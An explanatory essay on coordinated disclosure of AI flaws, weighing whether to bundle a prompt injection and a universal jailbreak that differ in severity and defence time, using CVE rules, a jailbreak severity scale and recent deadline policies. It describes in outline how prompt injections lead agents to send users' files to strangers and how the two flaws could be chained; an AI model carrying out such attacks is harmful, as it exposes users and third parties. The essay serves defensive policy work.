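# Bundling or separating AI vulnerability disclosures that differ in severity and time to defend

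## What an AI vulnerability disclosure is, and what can be bundled

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after they have had time to act. The practice began with ordinary software, and researchers now apply it, with some difficulty, to AI models and the products and services built on them.

Most disclosure rules deal with one flaw at a time. A researcher who has found two must also decide whether to handle them together, and at which stages. Handling them together at any stage is bundling. The decision is easy when both flaws are in one product and one repair fixes both, but hard when they affect different companies, have different severity scores (ratings of how much harm a flaw could do, on a stated scale) and take very different lengths of time to defend against. A single disclosure date can then delay a disclosure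 that is ready or reveal the other flaw before defenses are in place. Nobody appears to have written about this exact choice for AI flaws, so answers must be inferred from general disclosure rules and from cases in ordinary software.

### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has received vulnerability reports and helped arrange fixes since 1988. The roles in its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* apply to AI with small changes. The finder is the person or team that discovers a flaw and reports it. The provider, called the "vendor" in ordinary software, is the company or project that offers the affected model or product. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between finders and providers and helps set dates. A deployer is an organisation that has to install a fix before it takes effect.

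The process starts when the finder discovers a flaw and sends the provider, or a coordinator, a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The provider's staff then try to reproduce the flaw, check whether they already know of it, and rank it against everything else waiting for attention.

After a flaw is reported, its details normally stay private for an agreed period called an embargo, commonly 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses a 90-day deadline and kept it when it changed other parts of its policy (Willis, 2025). Some embargoes instead last until the company permits publication. OpenAI's 2023 policy required finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days. A fixed deadline lets a finder plan a second disclosure around a date known from the start,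 whereas a finder who needs permission cannot promise anyone else a joint date.

Meanwhile the provider builds a defence, which may be a code patch, a new filter on the model's inputs or a change to the model. The defence time runs from when the provider receives the report to when those at risk have a working protection. Getting the finished defence to them can add weeks. As Willis points out, a patch that one vendor hands to another does nothing for end users until they download and install it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often skip this step.

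Publication usually means an advisory or a paper. CERT/CC places publication before deployment of the fix, which suits software whose users must hear of an update to install it. But a provider that hosts its own model can finish the defence before anyone outside hears of the flaw. CERT/CC says participants ask throughout the process, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" A finder with two flaws may have to answer differently for each.

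### Three kinds of flaw

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful requests. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk are others who might be harmed by what the model helps the attacker do.

In a prompt injection, an attacker targets another person's session with an AI system by hiding instructions in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email. The system then follows those instructions and might, for example, send the user's files to a stranger.

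The remaining kind is a conventional software bug in an AI service, such as a missing access check that lets one customer read another's conversations. An engineer who has never worked with language models would know how to fix it.

Providers and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in vulnerability disclosure at all. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collects the reasons that companies give for refusing jailbreak reports. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, take the other side. Their *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) argues that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of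 a jailbreak, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Google's objection is about stopping jailbreaks in general, whereas a finder who reports one technique needs only a defence against that technique. An embargo on a jailbreak therefore makes sense, provided that nobody takes its end to mean that jailbreaks in general have been solved.

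### Where a finder can send a report

Piao and colleagues took 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market analyst Gartner and looked for any public route by which an outsider could report a flaw, using data up to August 2025. They found none at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug-bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did better, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% lacking a reporting route.

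When companies mentioned an AI flaw, whether they accepted it depended on the kind of flaw. They accepted flaws that break an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer from seeing another's data, in 91% of mentions. The rate was 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. The jailbreak figure is based on only 11 mentions, three of them favourable, so it is just a rough sign that companies accept jailbreaks less often. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix one, as Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did when it patched a prompt injection.

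When one company builds a product on another's model, someone who finds a flaw may not know which model the product uses, or therefore which company can repair the flaw. Piao and colleagues want application companies either to forward reports of such flaws or to name the AI services they depend on.

In 2026, the options for reporting jailbreaks are somewhat better but still vary by developer. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting them, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must apply, be accepted and agree to restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

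Anthropic has since opened a different programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone may submit a jailbreak, but submissions are unpaid and don't require such an agreement. The finder may publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected providers. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though its usefulness depends on whether developers choose to respond.

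Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for reform, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they have also used these channels. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Even a single provider may require separate reports for flaws that a finder would rather report together. Anthropic's *Responsible disclosure policy* covers security bugs but not adversarial testing of its models, and the company asks finders to send jailbreaks to a different address. Someone who found a jailbreak and an access-control bug in the same assistant would therefore start with two reports.

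### Why bugs that AI finds matter here

Much of the recent change in disclosure practice comes from AI systems that find bugs in other people's software, rather than from flaws in AI. These systems can find bugs much faster than maintainers fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to find and disclose 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. That share understates how many will eventually be patched, because it counts only the patches Anthropic knows about and maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports.

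In July 2026 the CVE Program, an international body whose identifiers give each flaw a common name, held a forum on the subject. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) record complaints about duplicate reports, false positives and compressed disclosure timelines. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate reports in the time disclosure schedules allow. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, however, argued that only a small fraction of published flaws call for urgent action.

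The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which has an initial term of six months, lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in others' products, provided they notify the supplier before public disclosure. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* replaces the company's 90-day deadline for flaws it reports to others with shorter deadlines, graded by severity, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027.

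The case for shorter deadlines rests largely on rediscovery, which is when someone else, friendly or hostile, independently finds an embargoed flaw. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a researcher named Anand cites an embargo that collapsed within hours because third parties had found and published the same class of flaw. No affected software distribution had a patch ready. This is a single case from ordinary software, and it doesn't show how often people rediscover jailbreaks. But disclosure customs spread from one field to another, so a finder whose jailbreak takes months to defend against may soon face a customary deadline set with code patches in mind.

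### When two findings count as separate

A finder has to establish that two flaws are separate before deciding whether to bundle them. The most developed test is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026. The rules bind the numbering authorities, which assign CVE identifiers and should give different identifiers to flaws that are "independently fixable". When one condition causes harm only through another, the two count as one flaw. The programme's example is a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow does. An authority that is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one identifier.

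Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, which have since been superseded, a bug counted as "fixable" on its own if someone could create a code fix for it alone, even if the vendor repaired several bugs together.

The fixability test may never be applied to a jailbreak. Under the current rules, getting around an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. Many of the safeguards that jailbreaks defeat are such detectors. An authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI, but opinion in the field leans towards keeping identifiers for the surrounding software. Members of the working group that advises the CVE Board on AI stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which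 supplies both, holds that identifiers should not, in most cases, be given to individual models. The fixability test is still useful for jailbreaks, but only as an analogy.

Bug-bounty programmes commonly use a cruder rule of one flaw per report, often with an exception for flaws that do harm only in combination. This is an intake custom, and programmes word it differently. It exists because staff can route, grade and pay for a single flaw more easily than several together.

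Suppose a finder has two jailbreaks and the provider can stop both with one new classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The jailbreaks are still two flaws if the provider could block the first and leave the second working, but they are one if both depend on the same blind spot in the existing safeguard, so that any repair of it stops both. Often nobody can tell which is true until the provider has trained the classifier and tried both jailbreaks against it. While that is unclear, the CVE rule for uncertain cases points to one flaw. A finder who follows the bounty custom would have filed two reports long before the provider ran that test, and the provider might close the second as a duplicate. The count can also change later, because authorities may merge or split identifiers, or treat what an incomplete repair leaves insecure as a new flaw.

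When a single technique works on several models, the CVE Program's rules on shared code suggest how many vulnerabilities to count. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier, and products that do not share that code should each get their own. If the authority assigning identifiers is unsure whether the code is shared, it should assign separate ones. The default is the opposite when it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently. By analogy, six applications built on one company's model have one flaw among them, while six models trained separately by six companies have six.

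If a flaw lies in a specification or function that nobody can use securely, the rules assign one identifier to all the products that rely on it. One could argue that this applies to the technique because it exploits something common to all present language models, but the argument is weak wherever a provider can add its own effective safeguard. The security company Semgrep complained in *The CVE program's new rules*, a June 2024 post about an earlier version of the rules, of continuing ambiguity over dependencies, protocols and frameworks, and AI products rely on many of all three.

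Under the bounty custom the answer is again six, because each company runs its own programme and wants its own report. But all six reports describe the same technique, so publishing it for the first provider's model reveals it for the other five. Both rules count repairs, while an embargo protects information, so flaws that are separate under either rule can still be linked, meaning that publishing or fixing one makes another easier to find. A finder deciding what to publish and when needs to know about that link at least as much as the number of identifiers.

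### The four stages, and a worked case

In a hypothetical case, a finder reports two flaws on the same day. Flaw A is a prompt injection in one company's assistant, and flaw B is a universal jailbreak that works on the models of six companies.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Providers affected | 1 | 6 |
| Severity | Medium | High |
| Defence time | 14 days | 120 days |

The 120 days run until the last of the six providers has a working defence. Flaw B would probably count as six flaws under the CVE test, but it makes sense to count it as one here because a single publication would expose all six providers. Flaw A is the readier disclosure, meaning its defence is in place first. The company with flaw A may or may not be one of the six, which matters at some stages.

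Several vulnerabilities can share a report, an embargo, a fix or a publication, and the finder can combine any one of these while keeping the other three separate.

A joint report would be one submission to a coordinator that covers both flaws. The coordinator passes A to one provider and B to six, and from then on each flaw has its own embargo, fix and paper. Sending the same document straight to all the providers would be a mistake, since companies would learn of a flaw that they do not have and cannot repair. In CERT/CC's experience, leaks become more likely with more parties and longer embargoes. A finder also should not hold back a finished report to wait for a second one. In its 2023 policy, OpenAI asked for reports within 24 hours of discovery, which leaves almost no time to collect several.

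In a joint embargo, the finder reports A and B separately but agrees with everyone to keep the details of both private until day 120. The provider with flaw A can still switch on its defence on day 14. When the embargo lifts, the finder can publish A immediately and keep B for a conference a month later.

A joint fix is possible only where one provider has both flaws. That provider might release a single update that stops A and its own share of B, even though the two reports arrived through different channels and the finder plans to publish them at different times. This form of bundling needs the most care because users stay exposed to A if the provider holds back A's finished defence until the work on B is done, whereas a joint embargo only keeps them uninformed.

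Finally, the finder can combine only the publication of the two flaws. The embargo on A ends on day 14, and its provider may then publish an advisory. The finder is no longer bound by any agreement but chooses to wait and describe both flaws in one paper on day 120. From outside, this delay looks like a joint embargo, but the finder can end it on any day without asking six companies.

Publication can also come in parts. Under the trial policy that Willis announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero tells the public that it has found one and names the vendor and the product. The 90-day deadline does not change. A finder who copied this policy could announce A and B together in the first week and publish their details months apart.

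## Whether different severity scores call for different deadlines

In the worked case, flaw A has a medium severity score and flaw B a high one, which a finder might take as a reason to give them different deadlines. In November 2026, two bug-finding teams announced new policies that differ on this point. Anthropic will give companies less time to fix more severe flaws, while Google's Project Zero will allow the same time for every flaw it reports. The meaning of "medium" and "high" partly determines which policy, if either, a finder should copy.

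### What a severity score measures

The most common severity scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's help, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more are critical. In its list of flaws that Claude found, Anthropic gives 9.1 to one that let people without an account read the database of the publishing software Ghost, and 9.8 to one that gave an attacker administrator powers in the chat software Rocket.Chat.

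The base score leaves out how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how long a defence will take and how many people use the product. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends EPSS for deciding what to patch first. EPSS is little help to a finder with an embargoed flaw, because it only covers flaws that already have a CVE identifier, and many jailbreaks will never get one.

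CVSS suits flaw A, a prompt injection that sends a user's files to a stranger, better than flaw B, a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon. Flaw A breaches confidentiality, one of the things the formula measures. Flaw B leaves the provider's service running normally and every customer's data private. Its harm happens elsewhere, so the formula captures little of it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

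In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, saying that the field had no agreed way to describe how severe one is. The company wants developers and governments to discuss the risk from a jailbreak in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends the steps to be exponential, so that each level is several times more serious than the one below.

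An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two in the table describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores high when | Scores low when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The model's output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Attackers could already do the same with existing tools |
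| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | The technique works across many of them | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs advanced skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is public, or as good as public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

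If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced an output serious enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that no defence is likely soon. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings to make the overall risk materially worse.

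Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run code on other people's servers. Anthropic would treat a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, as more severe than one that gets a present-day model to find it, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. The present-day jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing.

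A CJS level therefore holds for a particular date. Flaw B's level could fall during a 120-day embargo, without any provider repairing anything, if a freely available tool caught up. Publication pushes the level up, because a technique's discoverability score is zero while a trusted finder keeps it secret and rises to the maximum the day it is published. So a finder using a CJS level to choose a publication date should score the jailbreak as if it were already public. Otherwise the score will be lowest when the finder is deciding whether to publish.

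If publishing flaw A makes a linked flaw B easier to discover, it also raises B's score. Someone who scored the two flaws separately before publication would have missed this increase.

### Who does the grading

Developers grade the jailbreak reports they receive, often by unpublished rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the results are inconsistent, so a jailbreak in one developer's top class may barely matter to another. They also think developers have reasons to grade low. Companies like to advertise how well their models hold up against outside testers, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a known risk could help someone suing the company prove negligence. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to findings but dispute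 the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent assessor. If the developer overruled the assessor, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. In the long run, they would like a third party to receive jailbreak reports and grade them all by one standard.

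The CJS scale is the closest developers have come to answering the complaint about how companies grade reports. Anthropic worked on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want similar scales for other dangerous domains. The rule against lowering a level limits one way of understating severity, but a company could still do so more obviously by scoring the axes low in the first place, and Anthropic would still be scoring reports about its own models. Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks at all and relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, which does not address how companies grade the reports they do accept.

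The critics rely on their own dealings with developers and an argument about incentives. This evidence makes it plausible that developers understate severity, but it doesn't show how often or by how much. A better test would be to send the same jailbreaks to several developers and compare the grades they assign.

Even then, six honest graders might give flaw B six different severity levels, because the models it affects are not equally capable and the same technique helps an attacker more on some than on others. Each provider could also argue that its own model adds little risk, since the attacker can get the same help from the other five. If all six argue this way, nobody records the full risk. A finder whose jailbreak works on several models needs one score for the whole group, from someone who assesses the models together.

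Disagreements with developers over severity seem less common for ordinary software, and Project Zero's disclosure FAQ (2019) describes them as rare. Finders can also get severity wrong, by rating flaws too high. According to the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude rated the flaws it found as more severe than outside assessors did. Anthropic's public ledger has room for separate ratings of each flaw from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. A joint report on A and B could similarly give each flaw's score, the scale used, who assigned the score and when.

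### The policies of November 2026

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then allowed another 30 days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would instead publish a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The team has also dropped the grace period and its special rule for variants of known flaws.

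Three days later Anthropic announced its own change. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details of critical and high flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch comes out before it publishes the full technical details.

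| From | Anthropic: critical and high | Anthropic: all others | Project Zero: any severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 2 February 2027 | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic argues that earlier policies assumed people would write fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the company's post: "Neither assumption holds today." Anthropic says models can help write the fix, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone running another. If both claims are true, 90 days is too long.

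The reasons that ITPro quotes apply equally to minor and severe flaws, so they don't explain why Anthropic has two deadlines. The argument for two deadlines needs two more premises. One is that a day of exposure to a severe flaw does more harm than a day of exposure to a minor one, which is close to being true by definition. The other is that maintainers cannot repair everything at once, so giving the severe flaw an earlier deadline gets it repaired sooner. Neither premise is among the quoted reasons, so this part of the argument is a reconstruction, though it fits Anthropic's commitment to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

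Project Zero argues that severity is no reason to keep one flaw secret longer than another. Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently, and language models have made that more likely. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team believes severity affects how much a flaw hurts users but not whether attackers will find it.

Project Zero also has practical reasons not to vary its deadlines by severity. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, the team reports only flaws of substantial severity, so their scores would vary little, and it admits that its analysis is not always perfect. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich says the parts of the policy that must be negotiated with vendors are becoming unmanageable. If severity changed the deadline,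 the team and vendors would have one more thing to negotiate.

The weakest premise in Project Zero's argument is that a flaw's severity is unrelated to its discovery. Attackers choose what to look for, and someone who wants to take over a server will search for flaws that allow it. The premise is more plausible for Project Zero's own reports, which are all fairly severe, than for flaws in general. It is false on the CJS scale, where ease of discovery is one of the four components of severity. There is also some evidence that a severe jailbreak can be easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

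### Whether the policies conflict

Simple algebra shows where the two positions differ. Let *S* be a flaw's severity, *T* the deadline, and *h*(*T*) the expected harm per unit of severity. Harm can come from attackers finding the flaw during the embargo, which is more likely when *T* is longer, or from the finder publishing before a defence exists, which is more likely when *T* is shorter. If severity multiplies both harms equally and doesn't affect the chance of discovery, the total expected harm is *S* × *h*(*T*). Doubling *S* then doubles the harm at every deadline, so the best deadline stays the same, as Project Zero concludes.

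Hurrying also causes losses, *c*(*T*), through overtime, botched patches and delays to other repairs. These losses grow as the deadline shortens, but they are about the same for severe and minor flaws. The total becomes *S* × *h*(*T*) + *c*(*T*). For a severe flaw, the losses from hurrying are small compared with the harm avoided, so the best deadline is shorter than for a minor flaw. This is Anthropic's conclusion. Two people who agree about everything attackers do could still disagree about whether deadlines should differ, depending on how large they think the losses from hurrying are.

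Several people in the field think harsh deadlines have serious drawbacks. The vendors that Project Zero consulted said that a harsh deadline could make them fix the team's reported flaws before more severe ones from other finders, and that some vendors might stop trying. In its FAQ, Project Zero had already conceded that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, but said vendors would go back to ranking flaws by impact once more finders set deadlines. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers to "just burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw that Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

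That is a strong record, but it comes from one prestigious team that picks its reports carefully, and it doesn't account for what those volunteers put aside to achieve it. Anthropic made far more reports and knew of patches for about one in eight, though many of the reports were too recent to settle the matter. The two records do suggest that hurrying does little harm when there are few reports and more when there are thousands. That is a reason to grade flaws by severity when a finder has thousands of them, and to skip the grading when it has only two.

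Google uses severity to set repair targets but not publication dates. Engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, use severity to decide what to repair first. They aim to get a patch to all users in under 30 days for a critical flaw and under 60 days for a high-severity one. Google's Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a publication date. Anthropic's policy uses one rating for both purposes.

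Anthropic's and Project Zero's policies conflict only slightly. From January 2028, both will allow 30 days for severe flaws, and their deadlines for less severe ones, which Project Zero seldom reports, will differ by 15 days. The gap is wider during 2027 because Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps. Both teams also set severity scores aside once attackers are using a flaw. Anthropic then aims to disclose it within seven days, regardless of the maintainer's rating, and Project Zero takes it out of its ordinary schedule.

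The policies differ more in whose severity rating counts. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. This gives maintainers a modest incentive to underrate flaws, though Claude's tendency to overrate them also gives maintainers honest grounds to disagree. A vendor's rating does not affect Project Zero's disclosure date. Severity-based deadlines for jailbreaks would create a stronger incentive to underrate, because the provider that rates the report is also the company that needs the time.

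### Applying the deadlines to flaws A and B

Both policies cover flaws that the teams find in other people's products, so neither applies when an outside finder reports flaw A or flaw B to an AI company. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally apply to reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic. A finder who cited these policies to give an AI company a 30-day deadline for a jailbreak would be applying a software custom to an AI flaw.

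The custom fits badly. The table below compares each possible deadline with the day on which the defence is ready.

| Deadline for publication | Flaw A (medium, defence on day 14) | Flaw B (high, defence on day 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days after the defence | 90 days before the defence |
| 45 days | 31 days after | 75 days before |
| 60 days | 46 days after | 60 days before |
| 90 days | 76 days after | 30 days before |

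Every deadline is safe for A and too early for B, whatever their severity scores. Graded deadlines make the mismatch worse, because B, the high-severity flaw, would go public on day 30 and A, the medium-severity one, on day 45, though the defence against A comes 106 days earlier. Anthropic's actual rule ends the deadline early once a patch is out, so A would go public on day 14, but because it was ready rather than because of its severity. Anthropic and Project Zero both allow exceptions when a fix is unusually slow, and a finder would have to rely on something similar for B.

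Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's level on the CJS scale partly because no defence is in sight. If someone then used that level to set the disclosure deadline, as Anthropic does with software flaws, the jailbreaks that take longest to defend against would tend to get the least time. Anthropic has not proposed this, and each rule is sensible on its own. A long period without a defence does make a jailbreak more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to publish the details sooner.

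The finder can properly use severity to decide how hard to push. If B has a high score, the finder is justified in asking often about progress, involving a coordinator early and pressing for a partial defence in the first weeks. A high score also makes it more important that nobody publishes the working details before every provider is ready.

### What score a bundle should carry

A finder who sends flaws A and B in one report may have to fill in a single severity field, and a coordinator or provider may rank the report by that score. The finder could enter the highest of the separate scores, their sum, or a score for the flaws used together.

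Taking the highest score for the whole bundle is easy and makes sure that nobody overlooks the worst flaw, but it changes how people treat the others. Under graded deadlines like Anthropic's, the bundle would count as high, and A's deadline would fall from 45 days to 30. That would still be enough time if A's defence took 14 days. If it took 40, the defence would be ready five days before A's original deadline, but ten days after the bundle's. The company responsible for A might also pull engineers off something worse because the report was marked "high".

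The same rule can hide a minor flaw. Suppose one provider has both flaws and opens a single ticket for them. Its staff discuss the jailbreak at every meeting, and the prompt injection, which they could stop within two weeks, stays open until they close the ticket months later. Similarly, a company that uses only the assistant with flaw A would see a high score in a joint advisory and could not tell that its own risk was medium.

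Adding the scores is worse. CJS levels are exponential, so adding two levels amounts to multiplying the harms. Suppose, for illustration, that each level is three times as serious as the one below. A CJS-2 jailbreak then weighs 9, a CJS-3 weighs 27 and a CJS-4 weighs 81. Two CJS-2 jailbreaks together weigh 18, less than a single CJS-3, yet adding their levels gives 4, which is critical. The total would also depend on how someone counted the flaws. Flaw B is one flaw for publication and six under the CVE Program's test, but filing six reports should not make it six times as severe. Flaws A and B could not be added in any case, because A's score would come from CVSS or something like it and B's from a scale for jailbreaks, and "medium" on one has no fixed relation to "high" on the other.

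A combined score is useful when an attacker can use the flaws together. Chromium's medium class already includes flaws that are harmless alone but could do harm in combination with others, and the CJS scale lets an assessor raise a level for the same reason. Whether flaws can be combined also affects what a finder should publish. In its FAQ, Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly on the ground that it usually reveals only one part of a chain, which leaves an attacker with substantial work to do. An attacker would not have to do that work if a joint paper described every part.

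Flaws A and B can combine only if the assistant with flaw A runs on one of the six models that the jailbreak affects. Otherwise, the flaws have separate attackers and victims, and a combined score would describe an attack that nobody can carry out. If the assistant does run on one of those models, an attacker might be able to use the prompt injection to bring the jailbreak into another person's session, where the assistant may have access to files and tools that the attacker lacks. The two flaws together could then be worse than either score suggests.

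Repairing either flaw stops the combined attack. Defending against A is the quickest way to do this because it takes 14 days, so the combined score is a reason for that provider to move A up its queue, and not for anyone to hold A until day 120. Once A's defence is working, each flaw goes back to its own score, provided that the defence holds.

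## How the providers affected and the time to defend differ

In the worked case, flaw A takes 14 days to defend against and flaw B takes 120. The gap depends on which part of its system each provider has to change and whether the provider still controls every copy of the model, and only slightly on the severity scores.

### Fast and slow defences

AI companies usually run several defences at once. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring (reviewing past use for signs of abuse). After a report, the company can strengthen any of these, but some take much longer to strengthen than others.

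Blocking an account is quick because the model doesn't change, but anyone else can still use the technique. Switching off a feature or a whole model stops all attackers but also cuts off honest users. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay after an attack corrupted what Tay learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organisations, uses this case to show how patching a model differs from patching software.

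A classifier takes more work, but the provider can replace it without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that uses more. To update a classifier, staff gather or generate examples of what it should block, train it on them alongside harmless requests, and check how much it now blocks by mistake.

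Retraining the model itself requires far more checking, because removing one behaviour can disturb others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* noted in 2020 that it was unclear how a company could show that a "patched" model no longer had the flaw and still worked as well as the old one.

The slowest repair is probably redesigning an agent, a product that uses tools such as email on the user's behalf. A prompt injection is dangerous when the same agent reads strangers' messages, can open private files and can send data out. A filter catches some attempts, but to remove the danger the company may have to take away one of those abilities or make the user approve each use. Either change disrupts customers who rely on the agent. Flaw A's 14 days would fit a filter or a disabled feature better than a redesign.

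All the documented times in the table come from Anthropic. "None found" doesn't mean that no company has published one.

| Defence | Documented time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | None found | Other people can still use the technique |
| Switch off a feature or model | Same day, for Fable 5 in June 2026 | Honest users lose it too |
| Update a classifier | At most 18 days from the government's order, for the Fable 5 jailbreak; "several weeks" for a biology classifier | Blocks some harmless requests |
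| Retrain the model | None found | May change other behaviour |
| Redesign an agent | None found | Removes or slows useful functions |

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

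The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. That is closer to three weeks than the two weeks reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

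Anthropic regards the jailbreak as minor. In its tests, less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise the company on other points, also call the jailbreak narrow and refer to it only as "alleged". This jailbreak is separate from the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, which a hacker claimed shortly after the launch.

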